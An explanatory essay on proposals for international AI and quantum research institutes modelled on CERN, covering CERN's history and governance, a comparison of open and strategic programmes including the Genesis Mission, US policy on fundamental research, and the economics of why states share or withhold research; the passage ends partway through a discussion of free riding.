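# International research institutes for AI and quantum technology on the CERN model

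## What is CERN, and why is it a model for AI and quantum research?

CERN is the European laboratory for particle physics, the study of the smallest constituents of matter. It straddles the border between Switzerland and France near Geneva, and 25 member states fund and govern it under a 1953 treaty. Physicists there use the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre underground ring, to accelerate protons to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. In 2012 they discovered the Higgs boson in these collisions, the last missing particle of the Standard Model of particle physics. The World Wide Web also began at CERN, which made it free for anyone to use.

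People who want governments to do expensive research together often cite CERN as a model. The London policy institute Chatham House describes a "CERN for AI" as an increasingly prominent proposal among academics and policymakers. There are similar ideas for quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of single atoms and particles of light for computing, sensing and communication. The full CERN model is a treaty-based laboratory that member states fund jointly, with shared facilities, no military work and published results, but few proposals adopt all of these features.

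### One machine for a continent

Physicists need higher-energy collisions to make heavier particles, which takes a bigger ring or stronger magnets. The equipment cannot be split into smaller projects, because half an accelerator produces no results and two accelerators of half the energy cannot make a particle that needs the full amount.

By 1947 a new type of accelerator in California had begun to yield discoveries that nobody in Europe could match. The physicist Lew Kowarski, who took part in CERN's beginnings, recalled in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961) that around 1950 no European nation was willing to pay for a place at the forefront of this research. Britain and France had money for physics, since they were already running large atomic research programmes of their own, but they were unwilling to spend it on accelerator research at this scale.

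The first public proposal came in December 1949, at a European cultural conference in Lausanne. Raoul Dautry, the administrator of France's atomic energy commission, read a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie, who called for an international laboratory with more resources than any national one. De Broglie did not mention nuclear physics. His precedent was the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which had maintained the standards for the metre and the kilogram for decades.

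Six months later, in June 1950, the American physicist Isidor Rabi took the idea to a conference in Florence held by UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science. The resolution he steered through authorised UNESCO to help set up regional laboratories in fields too large for any one country. The New York Times' *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950) reported the next day that UNESCO would help start the laboratories and leave the financing to others. Rabi had named physics, biology and computing as candidate fields for shared European laboratories, with accelerators to come first.

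Pierre Auger, who headed natural sciences at UNESCO, now had authority but no budget. Italy, France and Belgium together pledged about $10,000. Auger took the unusual step of choosing physicists to serve in a personal capacity and report to him, rather than asking governments to send official experts. By the time diplomats met in Paris in December 1951, the scientists had already decided what to build. They wanted an accelerator second to none in the world and a smaller conventional machine that could start work early. UNESCO had invited all its European members to Paris, but those in Eastern Europe did not reply.

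Eleven governments signed a provisional agreement in February 1952, and that October their council chose Geneva over Copenhagen, Arnhem and a site near Paris. The canton's voters approved the choice with more than 70% in favour. Twelve states signed the permanent convention on 1 July 1953: Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. It entered into force on 29 September 1954. By then CERN had 120 staff, and its leaders had started digging in May without waiting for the last ratifications. The large accelerator, a proton synchrotron, was complete in November 1959, a little under ten years after de Broglie's message.

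### How the laboratory works

Under Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the organization "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available. The same article limits it to research on high-energy particles and closely related work, and any new programme needs the votes of two-thirds of all member states. Members promise to facilitate the exchange of scientific information, but Article III lets each of them withhold whatever it considers sensitive for its own security.

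The Council governs CERN. Each member state sends two delegates, who share a single vote. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, one represents the government's administration and the other represents national science. Ordinary decisions require a simple majority, the budget requires two-thirds of the states voting, appointing a Director-General requires two-thirds of all member states, and admitting a new member requires unanimity. In practice, delegates try to get close to unanimity on every decision.

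Money follows income. In the Convention's basic formula, a state's contribution is

*B* × *Y* ÷ (sum of *Y* over all participating states)

where *B* is the amount to raise and *Y* is the state's net national income, averaged over the three latest years with statistics. The Council can cap the largest shares and lighten the load on poorer members, and it revised the details of the calculation in December 2025. In CERN's *Scale of the annual contributions of the Member States for 2026* the total comes to 1.232 billion Swiss francs. Germany pays 20.4% of it, the United Kingdom 15.1% and France 13.0%. Estonia pays 0.17%, or about 2.1 million francs. Germany therefore pays roughly 121 times as much as Estonia, and each has one vote in the Council.

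Large contributors do have more influence in a lower body, the Finance Committee. When it voted in June 2026 on whether to recommend the laboratory's annual report, approval required a majority of states and also states that supply at least 51% of the contributions. Germany, Britain and France together supply 48.5%. If all three had voted no, the other 22 states would have had 51.5%, just enough to pass it. This arrangement suits a group with no very large member, and it might not survive if one joined. *High Modernity in Geneva*, a scholarly chapter on CERN as an institution, includes the warning that the United States, China or Japan would dominate the budget and upset the balance of CERN's governance if they became members.

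The Convention does not promise that contracts will go back to the states that paid, a arrangement European officials call fair return or *juste retour*. CERN nevertheless tracks how much it buys from each country's suppliers. For 2025, it rated ten countries as balanced and two as very poorly balanced.

Total spending is higher than the members' contributions, since associate members, donors and partners in particular projects also pay in. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) gives expenses of 1.398 billion francs. The membership has doubled since the founding, with Estonia joining in 2024 and Slovenia in 2025, but CERN's *Our Member States* also lists departures. Yugoslavia left in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 and came back in 1983. The treaty does not bind members for long, since they can withdraw by giving notice, with effect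 from the end of the following financial year. Members stay because they have nowhere else to go. Europe's physicists accepted in the early 1960s that they could not do without a central facility, and comparable machines elsewhere closed or were never built, so a country that left CERN would lose its place at the front of the field.

CERN's founders took care that the laboratory would not belong to the country that hosted it. CERN has legal personality in all its member states, and its staff may not take instructions from any government. Its status in Switzerland rests on an agreement of 11 June 1955, which the *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) cites, and the site later expanded into France under a separate agreement. Switzerland pays 3.8% of the contributions and has one vote, like every other member state.

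Outsiders most often miss the division of labour between the laboratory and its visitors. The members' common fund pays for the accelerators but not for most of the experiments. Groups of universities and institutes from many countries design, fund and build the detectors that record the collisions, under memoranda of understanding that are not legally binding. CERN's management capped the investment cost of each of the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, at 475 million francs, and boards of funding agencies monitored the spending. The other teams can keep working if one runs late.

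CERN has a small staff relative to the number of researchers who use it. At the end of 2025, its budget paid for the equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff, according to the CERN report's appendices, and 12,639 outside researchers were registered as users. Most have their home institute in a member state, but the United States, which has never joined, has more users than any member state. At the end of 2024, institutes in the United States had 2,101 users, compared with 1,657 in Italy, the member state with the most (CERN, 2025).

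### Pure science and American interests

This account of CERN's founding centers on scientists who wanted an accelerator and statesmen who wanted a peaceful Europe. In *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (Physics Today, 2004), the historian John Krige instead interprets the founding through American foreign policy and finds several reasons for the US government to want European physics to recover.

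One reason was the supply of basic research. American officials believed that their country excelled at applying discoveries and that Europe was still good at making them. Alan Waterman, the head of the National Science Foundation, told a government commission in 1952 that radar, the atomic bomb, jet aircraft and penicillin had all grown out of open research abroad. President Truman had recently backed the hydrogen bomb, and Edward Teller, its chief advocate among physicists, wanted at least a quarter of American physicists on war work. If they left basic physics, the United States would benefit from having Europeans do it and publish the results. American visitors to a laboratory where Europe's best physicists talked freely could also learn what scientists elsewhere, including in the Soviet Union, were able to do.

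The main reason was Germany. After the war the Allies had banned applied nuclear research there, and as late as 1948 the American military government refused physicists in Göttingen a modest accelerator. By 1950 the United States wanted West Germany rebuilt as a barrier to communism, but inside European institutions that would restrain it. Rabi named West Germany as a possible member of the new laboratory before the country had joined UNESCO. In Krige's reading, membership let German physics recover while confining it to a place where it could do no military work.

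Herwig Schopper, a former Director-General of CERN, objected that this gave Rabi too much credit. Schopper (2005), in *Cern's Early History Revisited*, wrote that European physicists and the Lausanne circle around the writer Denis de Rougemont had both done preparatory work before the Florence meeting. Rabi himself said that he withdrew once the resolution passed. Krige (2005), in *CERN's Early History Revisited*, replied that the aim was to show that Rabi had a foreign-policy agenda when he spoke, not to assign credit.

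The two accounts fit together better than the exchange suggests. Schopper is mostly concerned with who had the idea, and Krige with why the United States welcomed it. Both can be right. The rule on publication, for example, served European scientists who wanted to work in the open, and it also gave the United States their results free of charge. Krige's evidence is stronger for the German policy, where he documents a change of course, than for intelligence gathering, where the article shows what officials hoped to gain from scientific exchange but not what they learned at CERN. The accounts do conflict if "pure science" means that politics stayed out of CERN, which it never did. Kowarski, an insider writing in 1961, already described CERN as a meeting of physicists who needed equipment with statesmen who needed a visible success for European unity.

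They also agree on the founders' most important choice, to leave out the reactor. Kowarski wrote that atomic energy had made governments willing to spend on physics but had also made them secretive. High-energy physics avoided this problem because it was close enough to atomic research to share its prestige but far enough away to avoid its secrets. Rabi insisted on the same point. A shared reactor would have set each government thinking about its own industry, weapons and private dealings with Washington. CERN succeeded as an open laboratory partly because its founders kept the strategically valuable part of nuclear science off the site.

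### AI and quantum computing in brief

Whether anyone can repeat that move in AI or quantum technology depends on what in those fields has strategic value.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Developers train them by processing enormous quantities of text, images and other data on specialised chips, adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model performs well. The processing capacity this requires, called compute, is the main expense, and in most proposals for a CERN for AI it has the role that the particle accelerator has at CERN. The finished weights are stored as a file. If a developer releases them as open weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it afterwards.

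An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1, while a quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both states, with a number called an amplitude for each. Measuring a qubit gives either 0 or 1, with odds that depend on the amplitudes. Describing *n* qubits together can take 2ⁿ amplitudes, so 50 qubits can require about a quadrillion. Programmers must make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out so that a measurement probably gives a right one. Qubits are fragile, so a useful machine needs many of them to do the work of one reliable qubit.

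Security agencies care about quantum computers because they could break codes. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but impractically slow for an ordinary computer to recover from their product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a shortcut for quantum computers that turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. For example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8 and 1, which then repeat every 4 steps. Raising 2 to half that number of steps gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer cannot find the length of the pattern in any reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could. Replacement encryption that should resist this attack exists, but installing it everywhere takes years. In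 the meantime, anyone can record encrypted traffic and keep it until such a machine arrives.

AI and quantum technology are both dual use, meaning they have civilian as well as military or intelligence uses. An AI model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for attackers. A quantum computer that simulates molecules for a drug company could, if large enough, also decrypt private messages. Governments respond with export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or knowledge abroad. These controls can also cover giving foreign nationals access at home, so a laboratory with visitors from all over the world would have to deal with them every day.

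### What the proposals keep and what they leave out

Advocates of a CERN for AI want to copy CERN's most visible features, such as pooled government money, a large shared facility and a staff from many countries. Chatham House would also consider copying its Council, in which member states have equal votes, and its intergovernmental legal status, which it says makes CERN better protected from political pressure than any national laboratory could be. In the magazine *CERN Courier*, the policy researchers Lynn and Salzman put more weight on CERN's less visible rules: no military technology, project decisions made mainly by scientists, and a strong policy of sharing intellectual property.

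Proposals for a CERN for AI usually drop those less visible rules, most clearly the one on publication. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, has argued for an international institute that does its research in a controlled and centralised setting. That is hard to reconcile with the publication rule in Article II, because the weights of a frontier model are a research result, and publishing them would give everyone the model. Proposals of this kind tend to offer structured access instead, which lets approved researchers study a system under set conditions without taking a copy away. The ban on military work is also hard to carry over, because general-purpose models have direct military uses, whereas CERN's founders could choose a field one step removed from the bomb.

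An AI data centre consists of thousands of near-identical chips, which Chatham House counts as an advantage because a new institute could grow much faster than a physics laboratory. This also weakens the original case for pooling resources. A state that buys a tenth of a data centre gets something it can use, so the argument for a joint one has to rest on the high cost of frontier computing, which companies have already paid. CERN could offer physicists an instrument they could not find at home, whereas Chatham House expects a public AI institute to depend on private firms for access to the best systems, and to struggle to recruit people who could work on those systems directly.

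Some proposals avoid this by having the institute work on AI safety instead of building a frontier model. That may be the better goal, but it doesn't give people one huge, sharply defined machine to build. Looking back, Kowarski thought the appeal of such a machine was decisive and explained much of why CERN had got going so quickly. He thought it stirred people in a way that "international togetherness" did not.

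## What separates a scientific commons from a strategic programme?

CERN could publish its results because its founders chose a field with little direct military or commercial use. An institute for AI or quantum technology would seldom have that choice, so its members would have to decide how open each of its rules should be. At one end of the range is a scientific commons, which is research whose results, and often facilities, are open under shared rules to people beyond those who paid for them. At the other is a strategic technology programme, which a state or bloc funds to gain an economic, military or bargaining advantage and controls access to preserve that advantage.

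In a 1942 essay now known as *The Normative Structure of Science*, the classic account of scientific openness, the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists treat findings as common property. Discoverers get recognition but no right to decide who uses their discovery, and secrecy breaks the norm. Merton's account describes what scientists approve of in public better than it describes how they behave. For *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 researchers who studied the moon rocks and found that they also had reasons to defend secrecy, such as protecting their work from rivals.

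The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David (1994), in *Toward a New Economics of Science*, explained why scientists publish their findings. In open science the credit goes to whoever announces a finding first, so even a selfish researcher wants to disclose it. In proprietary technology the reward is profit from something competitors lack, so firms use secrecy or patents. A chemist who works out how to make a molecule might publish the method at a university and patent the same method at a company. On this account, whether research is open science depends on what the institution rewards rather than on the subject.

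In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom emphasise rules. Ostrom had studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users ran for generations by agreeing who could take what and how to punish cheats. A commons in this sense can have members, entry conditions and penalties. Reading a database doesn't wear it out the way grazing wears out a pasture, but the database will decay if too few people contribute or nobody pays for its upkeep.

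### Sharing results and sharing machines

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the provider can keep people out. A published theorem is a public good, because anyone can use it without using it up. A database behind a members' password is a club good, because all the members can use it at once but outsiders can't get in. When one group gets an hour on a telescope or a supercomputer, less time is left for others, so that time is neither a public good nor a club good.

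Most of what CERN produces is easy to share. Once a detector has recorded a collision, thousands of physicists can analyse the same data at the same time, which helps explain how one large ring can serve so many users. CERN's smaller beam lines, where groups test equipment, are harder to share, so someone has to divide the available weeks among the groups.

A shared AI institute would have the beam-line problem on a much larger scale. A cluster of 10,000 chips running all year supplies 87.6 million chip-hours. A team that takes the whole cluster for three months to train one model uses about 22 million of them, which nobody else can then use. The finished weights are easy to copy, but running them also requires chips. Members could therefore agree to publish every result and still disagree over who gets to use the cluster.

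### Six tests

Six questions help to place a programme between the two ends:

1. **Who may join?** A commons has entry conditions that outsiders can realistically meet, whereas a strategic programme picks allies or admits only its own nationals.
2. **Who may use the facility?** Scientific merit decides in a commons. Nationality or a security clearance decides in a strategic programme.
3. **What must be published?** The important point is whether publication is a duty or a permission that somebody can refuse.
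4. **Who owns the results?** Patents and exclusive licences can close off a finding that everyone is free to read about.
5. **How far is the work from application?** The closer a result is to a product or a weapon, the more a sponsor loses by sharing it.
6. **What purpose does the funder state?** This may not be the real purpose, but officials will cite it when they have to choose between openness and advantage.

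The table applies them to CERN and three other programmes. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. The Human Genome Project determined the sequence of human DNA. The Genesis Mission is a US government programme, led by the Department of Energy, to speed up science with AI.

| Test | CERN | Manhattan Project (1942–46) | Human Genome Project (1990–2003) | Genesis Mission (December 2026) |
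|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | States, if every member agrees | The US, with Britain and Canada as partners | Centres from any country that accepted common rules; 20 centres in six countries took part | US institutions lead; foreign ones may join teams; Japan is a partner state |
| Who may use the facility | Researchers from around the world, through collaborations | Cleared staff who needed access for their work | No central facility; anyone could use the data | Vetted users of a secure computing platform |
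| What must be published | Scientific results | Nothing without official approval | DNA sequence, preferably within 24 hours | Results of research grants, with exceptions; some work is classified |
| Who owns the results | CERN and its collaborators hold technology rights; the findings are open | The US government, which filed patents in secret | Nobody; the sequence is in the public domain | Grant recipients may keep their inventions |
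| Distance from application | Far | None; the product was a weapon | Moderate; raw material for medicine | From particle theory to weapons components |
| Stated purpose | Fundamental research and European cooperation | A bomb before Germany had one | Knowledge for science and health | US technological dominance and faster science |

CERN is least open in its membership. Its Council is a club, but the physics it funds is a public good. The Manhattan Project was the opposite of a commons on almost every test, but its scientists still needed some openness among themselves. General Leslie Groves, who ran it for the US Army, wanted each group to know only what its own task required. At Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb, Robert Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium at which scientists from different groups could discuss the whole problem. These discussions were a small club good,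 shared among the scientists but closed to outsiders.

### How the genome stayed open

The human genome is a string of about three billion chemical letters. Laboratories in the 1990s could read it only in short fragments, which computers then joined into longer stretches. Researchers commonly kept such data private until they had a paper ready.

In February 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda. John Sulston of the Sanger Centre in Britain and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis persuaded them to put every assembled stretch of DNA longer than 1,000 letters into public databases, preferably within 24 hours. Sulston and Waterston had already shared data this way while sequencing a small worm, partly because it helped laboratories coordinate and check each other's work. Daily release also made it harder for anyone to patent the raw sequence.

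*The Bermuda Triangle* (Kathryn Maxson Jones, Rachel Ankeny and Robert Cook-Deegan, 2018) found that the principles also depended on who funded the work. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, funded about 90% of the human sequencing. Germany, France and Japan had existing or planned data policies that conflicted with daily release, and they had to make exceptions to stay in the consortium. So the rules of this commons were enforced, much as Hess and Ostrom would expect.

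In May 1998, the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a serious competitor to the public genome project. Their company, soon named Celera, planned to sequence the genome in three years and sell access to its database. The Bermuda principles helped Celera, which could download the public project's data every day and add it to its own, while the public project could not use Celera's data. But the principles also damaged Celera's business, because customers would not pay for long for data they could get free.

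In response, the Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its support for the Sanger Centre within days, and the public consortium brought its first draft forward to 2000. The consortium and Celera announced their drafts together at the White House that June and published them in February 2001. The journal *Science* let Celera keep its sequence on the company's own website, where academics could download limited amounts if they agreed not to pass them on. Celera released its data to the public database in 2005.

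The rivalry also allowed an unusually good comparison of open and restricted results. Celera restricted access to the genes it sequenced first, until the public project sequenced them again. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared those genes with others the public project had sequenced over the same period. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%, even though they lasted only a couple of years. The comparison cannot show whether the race brought the public sequence forward, which would count in Celera's favour. It is still strong evidence that access rules affect what people do with a result, and that a short period of exclusivity can reduce that work even after it ends.

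### The Genesis Mission after one year

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published by the White House as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a "race for global technology dominance" and compares the mission with the Manhattan Project. According to El Español's newspaper column *Innovar en lo inimaginable o morir* (2026), a later presidential report grouped Genesis with the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Human Genome Project. The grouping is odd with respect to access, because the Human Genome Project released its data publicly while the Manhattan Project kept its research secret.

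The order creates a computing platform that links the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. It requires strict vetting of users and compliance with classification and export-control rules. It also directs officials to look for opportunities for international collaboration, "to the extent appropriate".

The terms for research grants are more open than the language of the order suggests. In its call for applications, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), the Department of Energy expects grant recipients to publish their results and make their papers free to read. They may keep the rights to their inventions but must manufacture resulting products substantially in the United States unless they can show this is not commercially feasible. The department may let them withhold some commercially valuable data for five years, and occasionally longer.

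Investigators do not have to be US citizens. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) allows a foreign institution to join a team but not lead it. Applicants should show that the institution offers something no American partner could. Organisations on any of several government lists, including one of Chinese military companies, may not take part.

By October 2026 the Genesis Mission had 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists some of the larger ones. MIT leads one on basic particle theory, which would fit at CERN, and a private company leads another to simulate its planned fusion device. Other parts of the programme are secret or military. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after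 American nuclear weapons, handles classified AI development. In July the trade publication FedScoop described a list of 33 national challenges that included speeding up the design of weapons components.

Japan became the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission in June. Each government plans to invest $500 million over five years, and joint teams will use both countries' supercomputers, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). Under the agreement, each country's researchers are to receive the same permissions as the other's own researchers. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, said further partners would be "strong allies" with democratic values, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026). The two governments had not yet settled how to share important data.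 Genesis is open only to selected partners, though its terms for them could become fairly generous.

The clearest example of a commons within Genesis is its plan for open AI models. In August the Department of Energy (2026) announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight scientific model that it called a "shared public asset". Universities, companies and laboratories can apply to contribute data. Arcee AI (2026), which is building the model with the department, said that material enters the programme only after an official release review.

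Funding may determine which part of Genesis grows. Around 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion by late November, and companies had pledged another $2.5 billion in computing and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Congress had not passed a budget for 2027, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December. A Senate committee had proposed about $468 million for Genesis work at the Department of Energy. FedScoop reported in July that the Defense Department was on track to commit more than $1.3 billion in the same year, nearly three times as much. Zhang (2026) notes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has also had to deny reports of diverting other research funds to Genesis. If the reports were right, some of the money for Genesis would come from ordinary open science.

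### The American line around fundamental research

Since 1985, the United States has had an official policy on where open research ends. President Reagan established it on 21 September of that year by signing National Security Decision Directive 189, or NSDD-189. American officials and scientists had been arguing for about a decade over whether to restrict scientific communication. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a Physics Today commentary, traced that debate to a 1976 Pentagon advisory report.

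The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and use of products. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government should classify the work.

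In 2001 COGR, an association of American research universities, interpreted this as requiring the government to decide, before awarding money, whether to classify a project or leave the university free to publish and to employ foreign researchers. Universities like the rule because it spares them a middle category of work that is unclassified but not entirely free of restrictions. The rule also binds universities. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) guidance does not count work as fundamental if the sponsor restricts publication or the participation of foreigners.

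The line between open and restricted research was never as firm as universities hoped. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary on the new directive, pointed to a loophole through which the administration could reassert control. The directive also makes an exception for restrictions in other laws, which include export controls. Congress later put all satellites, including research satellites, under stricter export rules, and universities found that scientific instruments had become controlled goods. The policy survived, and the Department of Defense's memorandum *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008) reaffirmed it for the military's own contracts.

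NSDD-189 works best when a finding is far from practical use. A paper on nuclear structure may eventually help someone build something, but the reader still needs engineers, materials and years of work, so the government can leave the paper alone and control the equipment. Software takes less work to put to use. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method with its source code, and the State Department treated the code as a munition that required an export licence. Bernstein sued and won in the lower courts on the ground that source code is a form of speech, and the government later relaxed its rules.

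Model weights are a harder case than source code because they are both a research result and a working product. Other researchers need them to check or extend the training experiment that produced them. But anyone with enough chips can also download the weights of a capable model and use it the same day, without understanding how it was made. Under the definition in NSDD-189, weights therefore count both as research that people often publish and as a product whose use governments may restrict. Mondaq's *Genesis Mission* commentary warns companies that weights, training methods and technical outputs from the programme may all fall under export restrictions.

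The definition also depends on what people ordinarily publish, which is a poor guide to danger. Whether a model looks like fundamental research or proprietary work depends on how many laboratories release their weights, regardless of how much harm the model could do. Publishing custom was a tolerable guide in physics, where turning a published result into something dangerous usually took a lot of further work. It is much less reliable in AI, where the published model can itself be dangerous.

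### A scale with one-way steps

A scientific commons and a strategic programme differ by degree, on several scales. Genesis is fairly open on publication and fairly closed on membership. Averaging the two would hide this difference, which matters to a foreign university that can read the results but not lead a project. The Human Genome Project had no shared facility but was more open with its data than CERN, whose large experiments generally keep recent collision data for their own members for several years before releasing it.

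Programmes and whole fields can also move between openness and secrecy. Chemists in Berlin published the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939, and physicists discussed it openly for months. By 1940 American researchers were voluntarily holding back papers, and in 1942 the Army took over the bomb project. Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government released the Smyth Report, a detailed public account of the project. In 1946 Congress restricted access again, even for the British, who had helped build the bomb. In 1955 governments shared a great deal of reactor science at a conference in Geneva.

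Individual results are closer to being either open or closed. The physicists who went silent in 1940 could not take back what they had printed in 1939. A programme can start withholding results, but it cannot withdraw those it has already published, and the same is true of open weights. This gives cautious governments a reason to start closed and open up later. But a programme that starts closed acquires staff, contractors and habits that depend on secrecy, and Williams's evidence suggests that even temporary closure does some harm.

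### Motives and access rules

A sceptic might reply that all large science programmes are strategic, so the scale only measures how well they hide it. The history supports much of this. American officials backed CERN partly to keep German physics in a safe place. The US Department of Energy took up genome research partly because it had long been interested in how radiation affects human genes. In 1989 James Watson, who then led the American genome effort, threatened to withhold data from Japan unless it paid a larger share.

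But these programmes still published. The American officials who hoped to benefit from CERN did so by reading the same papers as everyone else, and Japanese scientists got the genome data along with the rest of the world. A programme's motives don't determine its access rules, and a government can pursue its own advantage by sharing results. Argonne National Laboratory, for example, hosts the Genesis open-model project and wants to increase the supply of American open-weight models. Conversely, a laboratory that hid dangerous findings for the good of humanity would be neither a commons nor a strategic programme.

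The sceptic is right that motives matter over time, because they suggest what a sponsor will do when openness conflicts with its interests. How much they matter depends on how easily the sponsor can change the rules. CERN's duty to publish is in a treaty that can be amended only if every member state accepts in writing. The publication terms for Genesis grants are in a Department of Energy call for applications. The department amended the call three times in April 2026 alone, to change deadlines and paperwork, and did not need Japan's consent.

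## Why do states share research or withhold it?

The governments that pay for open physics at CERN also keep their weapons research secret. Whether they share research depends on what they expect to gain from a project and who else would gain from it, and rarely on principle.

The most obvious reason to share research is cost. A large machine costs the same however many countries use its results, so each new partner reduces what the others pay. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *America and the International Future of Science* puts the cost of the Large Hadron Collider at $4.75 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and says the United States probably would not have paid for it alone. The United States had started building its own collider, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, but abandoned it at 20% complete after spending $2 billion.

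Partners also bring people and data. Steve Holmes, a project manager at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, said in Symmetry's *global from the get go* that joint instruments let countries improve the skills they have and acquire ones they lack. Researchers who study a rare disease may need patients from a dozen countries to have enough cases. Sharing also makes checking results faster. Two separate teams at CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson on the same day, so physicists had immediate confirmation.

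Other reasons are political. A famous laboratory brings prestige, as the statesmen behind CERN knew. Publishing can also give a state influence over rules. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett notes that a technical standard generally becomes more valuable to each country as more countries use it, so a state that shares its method early has a chance of seeing everyone else adopt it. Openness can also reassure a rival, because visiting scientists can report what a laboratory is doing, though only for the laboratory they visit.

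A state may withhold research to keep a military lead. A new way to break codes is most useful while adversaries still use those codes, so publishing it would destroy much of its value. A government may also want its companies to earn rents, the extra profit from having something competitors lack, as Celera hoped to do with the genome. States can also use access to research as leverage in bargaining, as they do with money. The United States withheld payments to the United Nations and got its share of the regular budget cut from 25% to 22%, according to Barrett.

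States may also withhold research because they fear misuse, a reason that could apply even to a state with no rivals. A cheap method for attacking hospital computers, for example, would endanger the country that discovered it along with everyone else. Officials can cite misuse when their real aim is to protect a lead over other countries, and the restrictions on AI and quantum research from 2024 to 2026 often mixed the two motives.

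### A project that would profit both sides

Suppose two states, A and B, are thinking of building a research facility that costs 10. The results would be worth 8 to A and 9 to B. Neither will build it alone, since A would lose 2 and B would lose 1. If they split the cost equally, each pays 5, so A gains 3 and B gains 4.

Now suppose a more applied project has the same price but is worth 6 to A and still 9 to B, perhaps because B has the industry to exploit it. If they share the project, A gains 1 and B gains 4, so they should build this one too if each state looks only at its own profit.

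The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states often worry about relative gains, meaning what they get compared with what their partner gets. Grieco was a realist, and realists start from the premise that no authority above states protects them. A partner today may be an enemy in twenty years, and it will still have whatever it gained in the meantime. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists" because they fear that another state will pull ahead, even though they don't all want to be on top.

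Grieco put this into a formula:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own net gain, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much the state minds a gap between them. *U* is what the deal is worth to the state once it has taken the gap into account. With *k* at 0.5, the two projects look like this to A:

| Project | Worth to A | Worth to B | A's net gain | B's net gain | *U* for A |
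|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 |
| Applied | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 |

A joins the basic project and refuses the applied one, although it would gain from both. It would join the basic project at any *k* below 3, but the applied one only if *k* is below one-third.

Grieco expected *k* to be higher when the partner is a long-term adversary, when the state's own power is in decline, and when the matter concerns security rather than economics. He also expected it to be higher when a state can easily turn its gains into new capabilities in the same field, or carry them over into other fields. The last three conditions depend largely on the research itself, so the same two governments could have a low *k* for particle physics and a high one for AI. Gains from general-purpose AI models carry over into other fields almost by definition. In these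 terms, CERN's founders lowered *k* when they left out the reactor.

B can also win A's consent by paying a larger share of the cost. If B pays 5.25 and A pays 4.75, their net gains become 3.75 and 1.25, and A's *U* rises from −0.5 to zero. If B pays any more than that, A agrees. A small payment has a large effect because it both raises A's gain and narrows the gap. Tucker's *Partners and rivals* (1991), a study of joint projects in advanced technology, similarly concludes that the weaker partner has to compensate the stronger one for the lead it gives up. Tucker tested the idea on only two Franco-German aircraft projects, which is thin support, but the logic doesn't depend on aircraft. Fair return, a cruder way to limit the gap, evens out equipment orders but does little about who can exploit the results.

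### Who pays when the results are free?

So far A and B have kept the results to themselves. If they publish, each would like the other to pay for everything. A could save its 5 and still get results worth 8, which economists call free riding.

With only two states, neither can gain by leaving the other to pay for the basic project. B would lose 1 by building alone, so it won't, and A knows that. The project needs money from both states, and each has a reason to pay.

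A third state, C, might also value the basic project at 8. If all three split the cost equally, each pays 3.33 and C nets 4.67. But if C stays out, A and B still want to build, since they net 3 and 4 as before, and C gets the full 8 without paying. A and B can reason the same way, and if two of the three stay out, there is no facility.

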